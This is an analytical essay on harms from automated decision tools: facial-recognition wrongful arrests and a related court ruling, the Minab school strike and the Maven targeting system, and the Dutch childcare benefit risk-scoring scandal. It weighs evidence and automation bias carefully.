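According to the complaint, O'Connell's warrant application included the 93% match and the manager's identification but omitted Dillon's denial, the scar, the plate search, the words "regular customer" and the distance to Fort Myers. A judge's review is meant to be an independent check on the police, but this judge could assess only the evidence O'Connell had selected. A sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon on 26 August 2024, and he posted bond the next day. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after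 the arrest by the complaint's dates, although the complaint gives the interval as 69 days. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* calls him Richard and places the arrest in 2023, the year of the incident.

The police dispute that facial recognition was the only basis for the arrest. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that two witnesses picked Dillon from a group of similar photographs. The complaint describes only one such witness, the manager, and says nobody showed the girl photographs.

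The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office also arrested Jalil Richardson, a father of ten from Charlotte, North Carolina, over a car theft. Time sheets cleared him by showing that he had been at work in North Carolina, and prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him* puts his time in jail at nearly three months, as does the ACLU. Richardson said "over 50 days" in remarks quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Both figures could be right if he was counting only his time in the Jacksonville jail, since he first had to be extradited. He complained that nobody had contacted him or checked whether he was in Florida. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another wrongful arrest by the same office, of a 38-year-old man who lost his freedom and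 $45,000.

### Asking a witness about a lookalike

The manager's certainty must have looked like strong support for the match. She had seen the suspect several times and had no reason to favour the software's answer. The problem was that she was shown Dillon's photograph because the software had matched him to the suspect.

Police build a photo array by placing the suspect's picture among "fillers", pictures of people known to be innocent. Officers usually choose fillers that resemble the suspect. When a facial recognition search produces the suspect, he is in the array because he resembles the culprit. Even if he is innocent, he is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than the fillers do, and an honest witness with a fairly accurate memory will tend to choose him.

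A witness's identification is weaker evidence when facial recognition software chose the suspect, because the software selects people who look like the culprit. Suppose a search returns 11 people, one of them the culprit, so each has a 9% chance of being guilty, and a witness would pick the real culprit 60% of the time. If police had found an innocent suspect for a reason unrelated to appearance, such as an anonymous tip, the witness might pick him 10% of the time. An identification would then have a likelihood ratio of 6 (60% divided by 10%) and would raise the probability of guilt from 9% to about 38%. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike found by the software 40% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability rises to only about 13%. These percentages are invented, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them.

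A second witness does not solve the problem, since both witnesses would be comparing their memory of the same culprit with the same lookalike. Richardson's time sheets avoided this problem because his face had no influence on them. An employer can keep bad records, but there is no reason for the errors to coincide with an employee's resemblance to a car thief.

Witnesses often pick the software's wrong candidate from a photo array. The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches in the United States, and this happened in more than half of them. The ACLU goes a little far in arguing that a false candidate will almost invariably be the closest match in the array. Software and people judge resemblance differently, and Lipps says she looked nothing like the woman on camera. Using fillers who resemble the culprit as closely as the candidate does would also make the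 test fairer.

Jacksonville Beach had a written policy that should have prevented the arrest. Under the policy, search results were "strictly investigative leads" and officers were to act on "the agency's own identity determination". But the policy did not define that determination, and an officer could reasonably have thought that a photo line-up was enough. Detroit and Indiana have a more useful rule that prohibits an arrest based only on a search result followed by a photo line-up.

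### Alain Vizcay Osorio and the November 2026 ruling

On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using what seemed to be a forged Texas driving licence. The teller refused, and he left. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's security camera through facial recognition software, which returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man, according to *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026).

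At least one of the results had to be wrong, because the list included two men and only one had been at the counter. Osorio's lawsuit does not explain why Kilmer chose him. In it, Osorio alleges that he and the suspect had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair, and that Kilmer did nothing further to confirm the match. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) dates the arrest to 2024, while the Japanese news site Gigazine gives January 2025.

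Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. On 6 November 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith denied Kilmer's motion to dismiss the case. He held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime.

Kilmer had obtained a warrant, which would normally protect an officer who relied on it. But Meredith found "good reason" to believe that the judge who issued it would have refused if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he had identified Osorio. On this reasoning, an officer who uses a match must tell the judge where it came from, and a warrant obtained without that disclosure may not protect the officer.

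Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Meredith declined to grant it at this stage. When a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. No court has yet found that Kilmer arrested Osorio on the match alone, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The ruling may influence the Fargo case, but a district judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

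Police could easily satisfy the ruling if any second piece of evidence counted as corroboration. O'Connell had a second piece, because the manager identified Dillon. Courts will have to decide whether a witness's choice of a lookalike corroborates the facial recognition search that found him. For the reasons above, it usually adds very little.

### Experiments on judging candidates

The rule that a match is only a lead assumes that a trained person can tell good candidates from bad. White, Dunn and colleagues tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), using software that screens Australian passport applications for identity fraud. The software searched a large database of passport photographs and listed candidates. Participants had to decide whether any candidate was the person in the application photograph, and if so, which one.

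Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. In a second experiment, passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had extensive training and experience, beat both groups by 20 percentage points. Their error rate would therefore be roughly 30%, the figure that Dillon's lawyers give for professional examiners without naming a study. That rate includes failures to spot the right person, so it does not mean that examiners would accuse an innocent person three times in ten. The passport officers' results give police departments a reason to doubt that experience with the software makes people good at checking it.

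In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar the faces in a series of pairs were. Some volunteers saw a label stating that a computer had already judged the pair to be the same person or different people, others saw the same kind of label attributed to a human, and a comparison group saw no label. The labels shifted ratings by a full step on the response scale. The effect was the same whether the label was attributed to a computer or a human, even though the volunteers trusted human identifications less.

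The volunteers could tell matching from non-matching pairs as well with labels as without, but a "same person" label made them accept a weaker resemblance as a match. Such a label lowers both the wrongful override rate and the catch rate. Telling people to look carefully might not cure this kind of automation bias, because the volunteers were already looking at the faces. The finding is directly relevant to police work, because a detective who receives a "93% match" sees a pair of faces already labeled as the same person.

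Human and program judgements of a face match can be more valuable when made separately. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues gave people and programs 20 difficult pairs of faces and combined their separate ratings afterwards. Combining one examiner's ratings with the best program's was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. The examiners were less likely to repeat the program's mistakes because they had not seen its answers and it had not chosen the faces for their resemblance. A detective working from a candidate list lacks both advantages because the list consists of faces the program chose for their resemblance.

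### The police case for searching

Police departments generally accept that a match cannot justify an arrest by itself. A policy text published by the Kentucky League of Cities says that facial recognition may generate leads but does not establish probable cause on its own, and Florence's policy was similar. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would "probably kick you out of my office" if an officer offered a match as probable cause. His office defended itself in the Richardson case by calling the software "just one tool in a large toolbox for investigators".

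A facial recognition search can be valuable when police have a good photograph and another way to check the match. After a gunman killed five people at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper in Annapolis, Maryland, in June 2018, police had a suspect in custody who would not give his name. Fingerprint identification was slow, so they searched the state's photograph database and identified him. He later pleaded guilty. A wrong match would have wasted some police time, but it was unlikely to put a stranger in jail, because the suspect was already in custody and police could still check his fingerprints.

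Searches for unknown suspects also produce arrests. James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, wrote in 2019 that detectives had requested 7,024 searches the year before, which led to 1,851 possible matches and 998 arrests. About three-quarters of the requests produced no possible match, which suggests that the department did not simply pass on the top face every time. But the figures do not show how many of the 998 arrests were of the right person. New York has since had a publicly reported wrongful arrest, in April 2025.

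The ACLU's 15 cases cannot be used to calculate an error rate either, because nobody knows how many arrests nationwide began with a search. They are also probably an undercount. Lipps had used her bank account in Tennessee at the relevant times, and Richardson's employer kept time sheets. An innocent person who had been home alone would have had much more trouble proving that the software was wrong.

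## The strike on the school in Minab

Missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. American intelligence already had the information that should have prevented the strike. Officials say an analyst noted in 2019 that the building had become a school, but in a software tool with no link to the US military's main target database. The database still listed the building as part of a naval base. By contrast, the bank records and time sheets that cleared wrongly arrested people belonged to banks and employers, so police would have had to ask for them.

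The strike happened on the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, and the missiles were almost certainly American. As of late September, the United States had not officially acknowledged responsibility or published its investigation. Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

### A school on a former base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard navy base, which was a lawful target, and the school building had once belonged to that base. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a March 2026 CNN report by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, compares satellite images of the site. In 2013 the base and the future school shared one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently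 playing. A New York Times article, which the Oman Observer republished as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), adds that the watchtowers were gone, the walls were blue and pink, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt.

So the database entry had once been correct. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of potential targets, each with an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process thought this entry was probably the responsibility of either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command (Centcom), which oversees US operations in the Middle East. A former defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that specialists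 designate targets years in advance, and that a target may then go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike.

The analyst's note could have corrected the entry long before that. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Bloomberg story carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that the official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), a US official said that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

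The Decoder also reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target." If each reviewer compared the entry with the same old data, these reviews provided almost no new evidence. The 2019 analyst had looked at the site and seen that it had changed, but that finding, like the Kenwood cancellation, never reached the people who acted.

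Another list might have revealed the mistake. The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals, mosques and other protected sites. Most of the people who have described the failures did so anonymously, but Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press on the record that the list was well known to be out of date. He said the office stopped updating it after Hegseth cut its staff.

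### The attack and the death toll

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and the school's staff called parents to collect their children. Many children were still there when the missiles struck. Video verified by the New York Times shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, another CNN report.

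The most carefully documented death toll comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians in conflicts. The Associated Press reports that Airwars spent months checking public information and identified 157 of the dead by name. They were 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168.

Other figures are higher or less precise. Iranian officials gave the New York Times a toll of at least 175. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), an NPR story, gives at least 165, while Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168.

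CNN cites Iranian state media for a count of 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people. That count is hard to reconcile with the Airwars list, because it would mean that months of research had failed to identify 45 of the children. The Associated Press reports state media's figure as 168 deaths in all, so someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

### What Maven does and what people decide

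The US military ran much of the campaign through the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combines satellite and drone imagery, radar signals, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Its pattern detectors search images for objects such as vehicles. Language models, which at the time included Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents. Maven can also suggest targets and rank them by importance.

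According to the Washington Post, legal advisers review each nominated target and a senior commander approves it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

This could be true at Minab and still have protected no one. A lawyer told that a building belongs to a naval base will ask whether a naval base is a lawful target, and it is. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, observes that such a review would not have exposed the error because it would have started from the DIA's old classification. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Iran*, argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to do so.

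American doctrine includes an optional step, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence itself. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. The Decoder reports that Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, though it is unclear whether the review included vetting.

It is also unclear whether Maven suggested the school. The Washington Post reports that Maven identified targets for the American side of the operation, but it also quotes a former senior defence official who would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list. Both could be right, because Maven could have retrieved the old entry and suggested it. The suggestion would then have contained no new evidence about the building, and a reviewer who counted the database and Maven as two sources in agreement would have counted the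 same outdated label twice.

### What officials told reporters

The first detailed accounts appeared on 11 March. People briefed on a preliminary military inquiry told the New York Times that Centcom officers had created the strike coordinates from outdated DIA data, which labelled the school a military target. Investigators did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the data. CNN's two sources gave a similar account. The Washington Post's sources were less sure. One said that the military had identified the building as a factory, and another knew of an arms depot in the area but not whether anyone had confused it with the school.

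All of these people spoke anonymously, as did the official who told the Associated Press in July about the analyst's note. The satellite images and the missile video support their claims that the site had changed and that the weapon was American, but nobody outside the government can check what the database contained or who read it.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises a CNN report of 7 July. Three anonymous sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them. According to Common Dreams, the warnings were that the targets "needed to be re-vetted", and two of the three sources said officials ignored them out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists as the war began.

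The warnings were weaker evidence than the analyst's note. The note identified this building as a school, whereas a warning about the age of the data meant only that an entry might be wrong. If hundreds of entries carried the same warning, commanders had no particular reason to worry about Minab, but they did have a reason to look at a recent picture of every flagged site. In Minab, that picture would have shown a playground.

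Later in July, Cohen reported that the military had not carried out its usual full review of the intelligence. Within a week of the strike, staff had finished the first two stages of a damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. Nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts normally examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources called this omission unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Investigators submitted their findings to Centcom in April, and the official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures going back years.

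Cohen's sources say that Centcom let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although the information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid another mistake.

In September Bloomberg described the unreleased review itself, again citing officials. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarises the review as finding that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. The headline is stronger than that summary, since AI was one of several causes and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything.

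No civilian-harm official looked at the Minab site before the strike. The Pentagon had reportedly cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) says the previous administration had hired approximately 166 people for this work, which is consistent with that reported cut.

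### Old data or reliance on AI

People who think AI played little role can point to a similar mistake from 1999. During the Kosovo war, the CIA wrongly identified the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because its maps were out of date. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three people. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* cites that case and argues that the Minab building was probably included in an old war plan. The officials who spoke to the New York Times in March also thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

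Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, goes further and says that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Software can compare old and new satellite images, and an internet search could have found the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. That is a good argument for using software to check targets, but it does not rule out AI as a contributor to the strike, because the military already had image-comparison software and still missed the school. Albergotti reports that it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison.

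The opposing view is that AI displaced human analysis. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes, and some Centcom personnel expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are accurate, some staff were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir says it was not responsible for providing.

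This would be a form of automation bias in which people overlook a problem because the software doesn't flag it. In CNN's account, the computer displayed a warning and commanders passed over it for the sake of speed, so they were not deferring to the computer. The two accounts may concern different people or different software, since CNN's sources referred to a target-development platform and Bloomberg's to Maven.

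Just Security raised another possibility in March, that software could have "laundered" the old mistake into the strike plan by giving it a false air of analytical confidence. Crootof compares the general danger to what happened in 1988, when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In Crootof's account, the ship's combat system displayed the airliner as a fighter jet, and the crew fired despite contradictory data. At Minab, the most specific contradictory evidence was in a tool that the target developers were apparently not using.

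On present evidence, human decisions explain more of the failure than AI does. Several reviews missed the error in the years before the war, when there was no pressure to hit a thousand targets in a day. Commanders also reportedly knew that their data were old. Reliance on Maven may well have removed the last good chance to catch the error, but that claim rests on anonymous descriptions of an unpublished document.

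### A thousand targets in a day

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's rate was about one target every minute and a half. Planners had prepared target lists in advance, so commanders did not have to find and judge each target in that time. But somebody still had to check the lists, and more targets meant either more checking or less attention to each.

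The number of mistaken strikes to expect depends on both the size of the list and the quality of the review:

mistaken strikes = targets × share of entries that are wrong × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose that 1% of the entries on a target list are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. A list of 1,000 targets would then lead to one mistaken strike. If the list grew to 10,000 and the same staff, with less time for each target, caught only half of the errors, there would be 50 mistaken strikes. These percentages are invented, but mistakes grow faster than the list whenever a longer list lowers the catch rate.

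Faster software could raise the catch rate if it saved time on gathering information and commanders gave that time to reviewers. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the military was using these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. That use sends work to reviewers faster without speeding up their reviews. A person familiar with the targeting process told the Washington Post that the volume could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts at Centcom.

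Still, a school does not move, so the military could have checked it before the fighting began. If rechecking each of 1,000 sites took two hours, 50 analysts working eight-hour days could recheck the whole list in five days. The real figure may be very different, and the Washington Post reports that planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war. But a country that chooses when to start a war can delay it by a week. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, so finding 50 qualified analysts might have been harder than finding the time.

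### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The software's records could show when the school entered the strike list and whether a person or Maven put it there. If planners copied the entry from an old war plan, Maven did not select the school, but it could still have affected the review. Investigators would therefore also need to know what the reviewers saw, including any warnings and the date of any image, and how long they spent on the entry.

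The most informative fact would be whether anyone vetted the intelligence before the strike. If analysts had several hours to vet the site and still approved it, their sources or methods were at fault, and Maven's speed mattered little. If they skipped the vetting because they thought Maven had done it, that would be strong evidence of overreliance on AI. If commanders cancelled the vetting to meet a deadline, the main cause was their decision to hurry, although AI may have made the tight deadline seem possible.

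One strike cannot show how often this process goes wrong. To learn more, the Pentagon could have new analysts check a random sample of the first day's targets against the imagery available in February, then do the same for an earlier campaign that did not use Maven. It could also give the original Minab file to analysts who do not know the case, and let only half of them use Maven. If both groups approved the target, the problem would be mainly in the file.

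### The changes to Maven

Since the strike, Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarised Bloomberg's reporting on 22 September. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. Analysts also receive more publicly available information about civilian activity, and the military has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

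These changes could plausibly have caught the Minab error. The database listed a naval building where public sources showed a school, which is about as clear an inconsistency as such software could find. But old intelligence is common, so the system may flag many targets, often for harmless reasons such as a new roof. If CNN's sources are right, the military already had warnings and commanders ignored them. A new flag will work better than those warnings only if somebody has to resolve it before the strike can go ahead.

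Maven also cannot correct the authoritative database. If it flags a school, an analyst can take the school off the current list, but the database will still list it as a military target. The next planner who consults the database, perhaps for another operation or with other software, will find the same mistake. Even with better detection, someone at the agency responsible for the entry still has to change it, and that step failed after 2019.

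Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own. Keeping people in charge of removals is sensible, since software that could delete targets by itself might delete real ones. But this means that how much the new flags help depends on having enough analysts to act on them, and the department has reportedly cut most of its civilian-harm staff.

### Early uses in Syria and Somalia

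Maven's effect on civilians is easier to study over many strikes than at Minab alone. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation published with The Intercept in November, examines Maven's early use, when it mainly detected patterns in drone footage and other imagery. The dates and places of that use come largely from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who reported that the military introduced the software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017.

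In one of the cases, US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in October 2019 when Maven detected a nearby vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

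The detector correctly identified a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the fatal error was judging that vehicle to be a threat. Whether it was one depended on who was inside and why they were there. Maven's detection could not show either, and the raid gave the commander little time to find out.

Shabibi reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased with the introduction of Maven and that there is no evidence the software reduced it. The military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so outsiders cannot compare those strikes with others. They can only compare recorded civilian harm before and after the software arrived.

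Such a comparison cannot show that Maven caused the increase. In March 2017, nine months before Maven's introduction, the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes then rose. More strikes could have harmed more civilians even if Maven had made each one safer. Changes in where the United States attacked, or in how thoroughly journalists and local people recorded casualties, could also have affected the trend.

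The result counts against confident claims that AI had already made American strikes safer, though the other changes could be hiding a modest benefit. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, the early Maven software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Newer versions may be much better, but correctly identifying a building or vehicle does not show who is using it.

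## The Dutch childcare benefit risk scores

Between 2013 and 2019, a computer model picked out each month the Dutch childcare benefit applications most likely to contain errors, and officials reviewed them. Unlike the reviewers of the Minab target, who had a wrong label for the building, these officials were given no reason for the selection. They could ask a family for documents, but they did not know which part of the claim needed explaining.

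The Dutch government refunds part of the cost of registered childcare to parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), low-income parents can get back up to 96% of the cost and high-income parents a third. The tax authority pays in advance, calculates the exact entitlement later and reclaims any excess. About 583,000 households receive the benefit, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The tax authority focused more on fraud from 2011, partly because of political choices. Pressure to tackle fraud grew after a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

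In the scandal that followed, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. The cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

### How the model scored a claim

The fullest official description of the model is *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament. In 2013, staff in the tax authority's benefits department drew up a set of indicators and gave the model examples of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. The model kept the indicators that distinguished the two groups and gave the most weight to those that did so best. For childcare benefit, these included income, existing benefit debts, having no partner, the number and ages of the children, the type of care and the distance between home and nursery. The score often rose substantially when parents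 paid only a small share of the childcare bill themselves.

The weights produced a risk score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Once a month, before payments went out, the model scored every new application and every change awaiting approval, and officials checked the highest scorers by hand. The data protection authority describes a monthly list of the top 100 and says officials in principle checked everything that scored above 0.8. The ministry says the number of checks depended on how many staff were free. Officials checked about 26,000 childcare applications in roughly 80 months, an average of about 325 a month, so 100 cannot have been the limit throughout.

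A high score delayed payments while an official reviewed the claim. Families with a new application received nothing until the official had finished, which sometimes took several months. Families already receiving the benefit kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase.

The model was "self-learning" in that staff retrained it on newer examples, including applications the model had selected and some chosen at random. The ministry admits that officials wrongly corrected claims when parents' documents failed to arrive or the department failed to record them properly. Staff could then retrain the model on each of those mistakes as an example of an incorrect application.

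One indicator recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, and a "no" raised the score. Staff had included it because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in their experience, foreign applicants made more mistakes. The indicator alone could not put anyone in the top group. The department dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer improved the predictions.

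The data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the model had no indicator for lawful residence, which the law requires of foreign applicants and which the department already had on record. In a second letter, also titled *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the finance ministry acknowledged that the model had used another indicator of foreign origin, the age of a person's citizen service number, which staff had included to show how long the person had been in the country.

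### Reviewing a file without the reason

Amnesty International reported that officials could not see what a score was based on. The finance ministry said in 2021 that the officials who reviewed the selected files did not know the score either. They saw the application and the department's records, and checked the claim against the legal requirements.

A reasonable argument for hiding a score is that it could bias the reviewer. In the face-matching experiment by Howard and colleagues, volunteers accepted a weaker resemblance when a pair was labelled "same person", and a score of 0.95 might have made an official more suspicious of an ordinary claim. But hiding the score does not make a review blind if the reviewer knows how files reach the queue. These officials belonged to a supervision team and had good reason to expect something wrong with any file they received.

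If officials had known why a claim scored high, they could have tested the reason. For example, a claim might score high because the nursery is 40 kilometres from the family's home. The claim may be false, or the parent may work next door to the nursery. An official who knows about the distance can ask for the employer's address to find out which is true. Otherwise, officials have to check the whole claim, and any fault they find may be unrelated to the distance.

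A search of that kind finds faults in most files. In an invented example, a claim has to meet 20 requirements, and an honest family has a 5% chance of slipping up on each. The chance of at least one slip is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An official checking one named requirement would find a slip in only 5% of the same files. A request to check can become a presumption of fraud when an official who already believes something is wrong finds a slip and takes it as confirmation. A missing signature is very weak evidence of fraud if honest parents forget to sign about as often as dishonest ones.

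Child-protection screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could at least compare a score with the family's full case file. European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but the Dutch officials needed an explanation of the scores to do their job.

### From a missing paper to a fraud label

The benefits department, by then a separate agency, later examined how officials had handled these files. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) covers 1,200 applications that the model selected and 1,200 that reached officials by other routes. The sample includes 100 model-selected childcare applications for which officials then stopped the benefit. Officials wrote to ask for information in 92 of these cases. In 88 of those, the family did not reply or replied incompletely, and officials sent a reminder in only 6.

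In most of these cases, the benefit stopped after a family failed to answer a letter fully. Fraudsters may well ignore such letters, but people who have moved, read Dutch poorly or don't have the document to hand may do so too. The law required the department to send a reminder and wait again before stopping a payment, but in some of its procedures it stopped the payment when it sent the reminder. A phone call could have cleared up many of these cases, but officials phoned the family or someone else, such as the nursery, in only 96 of the 600 childcare files the model had selected.

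Of the 100 families whose benefit stopped, 30 objected or asked for a revision, and 21 of those 30 succeeded. Even if some succeeded only because they finally sent the missing document, their claims had been at least partly sound.

Officials then applied the law in a way that turned small mistakes into large debts. Amnesty International reports that the tax authority could reclaim the entire benefit if the childcare contract lacked a signature or if parents paid their own share late or incompletely. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000. A family on the lowest income receives €11,520 and has to pay €480 itself. If it pays only €400, it is €80 short and owes the state €11,520. A high-income family that makes the same mistake owes about €4,000.

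According to Amnesty, the department automatically applied the label "intent or gross negligence" to parents it had marked as fraudsters if they owed more than €3,000, and these parents could no longer repay in instalments. Because the label depended on the size of the debt, it was not evidence of what the parent had intended. Officials applied it after about 12% of the model's selections for childcare benefit and about 1% of its selections for rent benefit. The agency suggests that the automatic threshold may explain the difference.

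Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The department refused to explain its decisions, and the official who had opened the file did not know why the model had selected it.

A parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy reported in 2024 that the model was originally meant to find applications with a high risk of error, and that the department had confused errors with fraud. Applicants can make errors because the form is hard to fill in. A department that keeps this in mind will respond to a high score by offering help, as the model's designers had partly intended.

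### The model's share of the harm

*The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports' account of a journalistic investigation, says that an algorithm played "a leading role" in the scandal. That is probably too strong, since even Amnesty, a severe critic of the model, calls it a "small but important" aspect.

The numbers support Amnesty. The model selected more than 80,000 people for checks on rent or childcare benefit, and the state has recognised about 5,500 of them as victims. By June 2021, 19,000 parents had received compensation, so at least 13,500 of those parents had never been selected by the model.

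Many families came under suspicion because of who looked after their children. From 2013 a joint team known by its Dutch initials, CAF, pursued organised fraud and mostly investigated childcare providers, which also affected the parents who used them. The National Ombudsman found in 2017 that the department had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice". It criticised ministers and officials, and also criticised administrative judges for upholding the all-or-nothing rule for years. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, abandoned the rule only in October 2019.

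The agency's 2024 study tried to isolate the model's effect by comparing the childcare benefit applications it selected with applications that officials had checked because the benefit was large. Treatment was much the same in both groups. Excluding 100 files in each group chosen because the parents were recognised victims, 146 of the 500 model cases and 145 of the 500 others belonged to recognised victims. Agency staff collected the data, but they had not worked on the model's cases before, and two outside professors reviewed the method.

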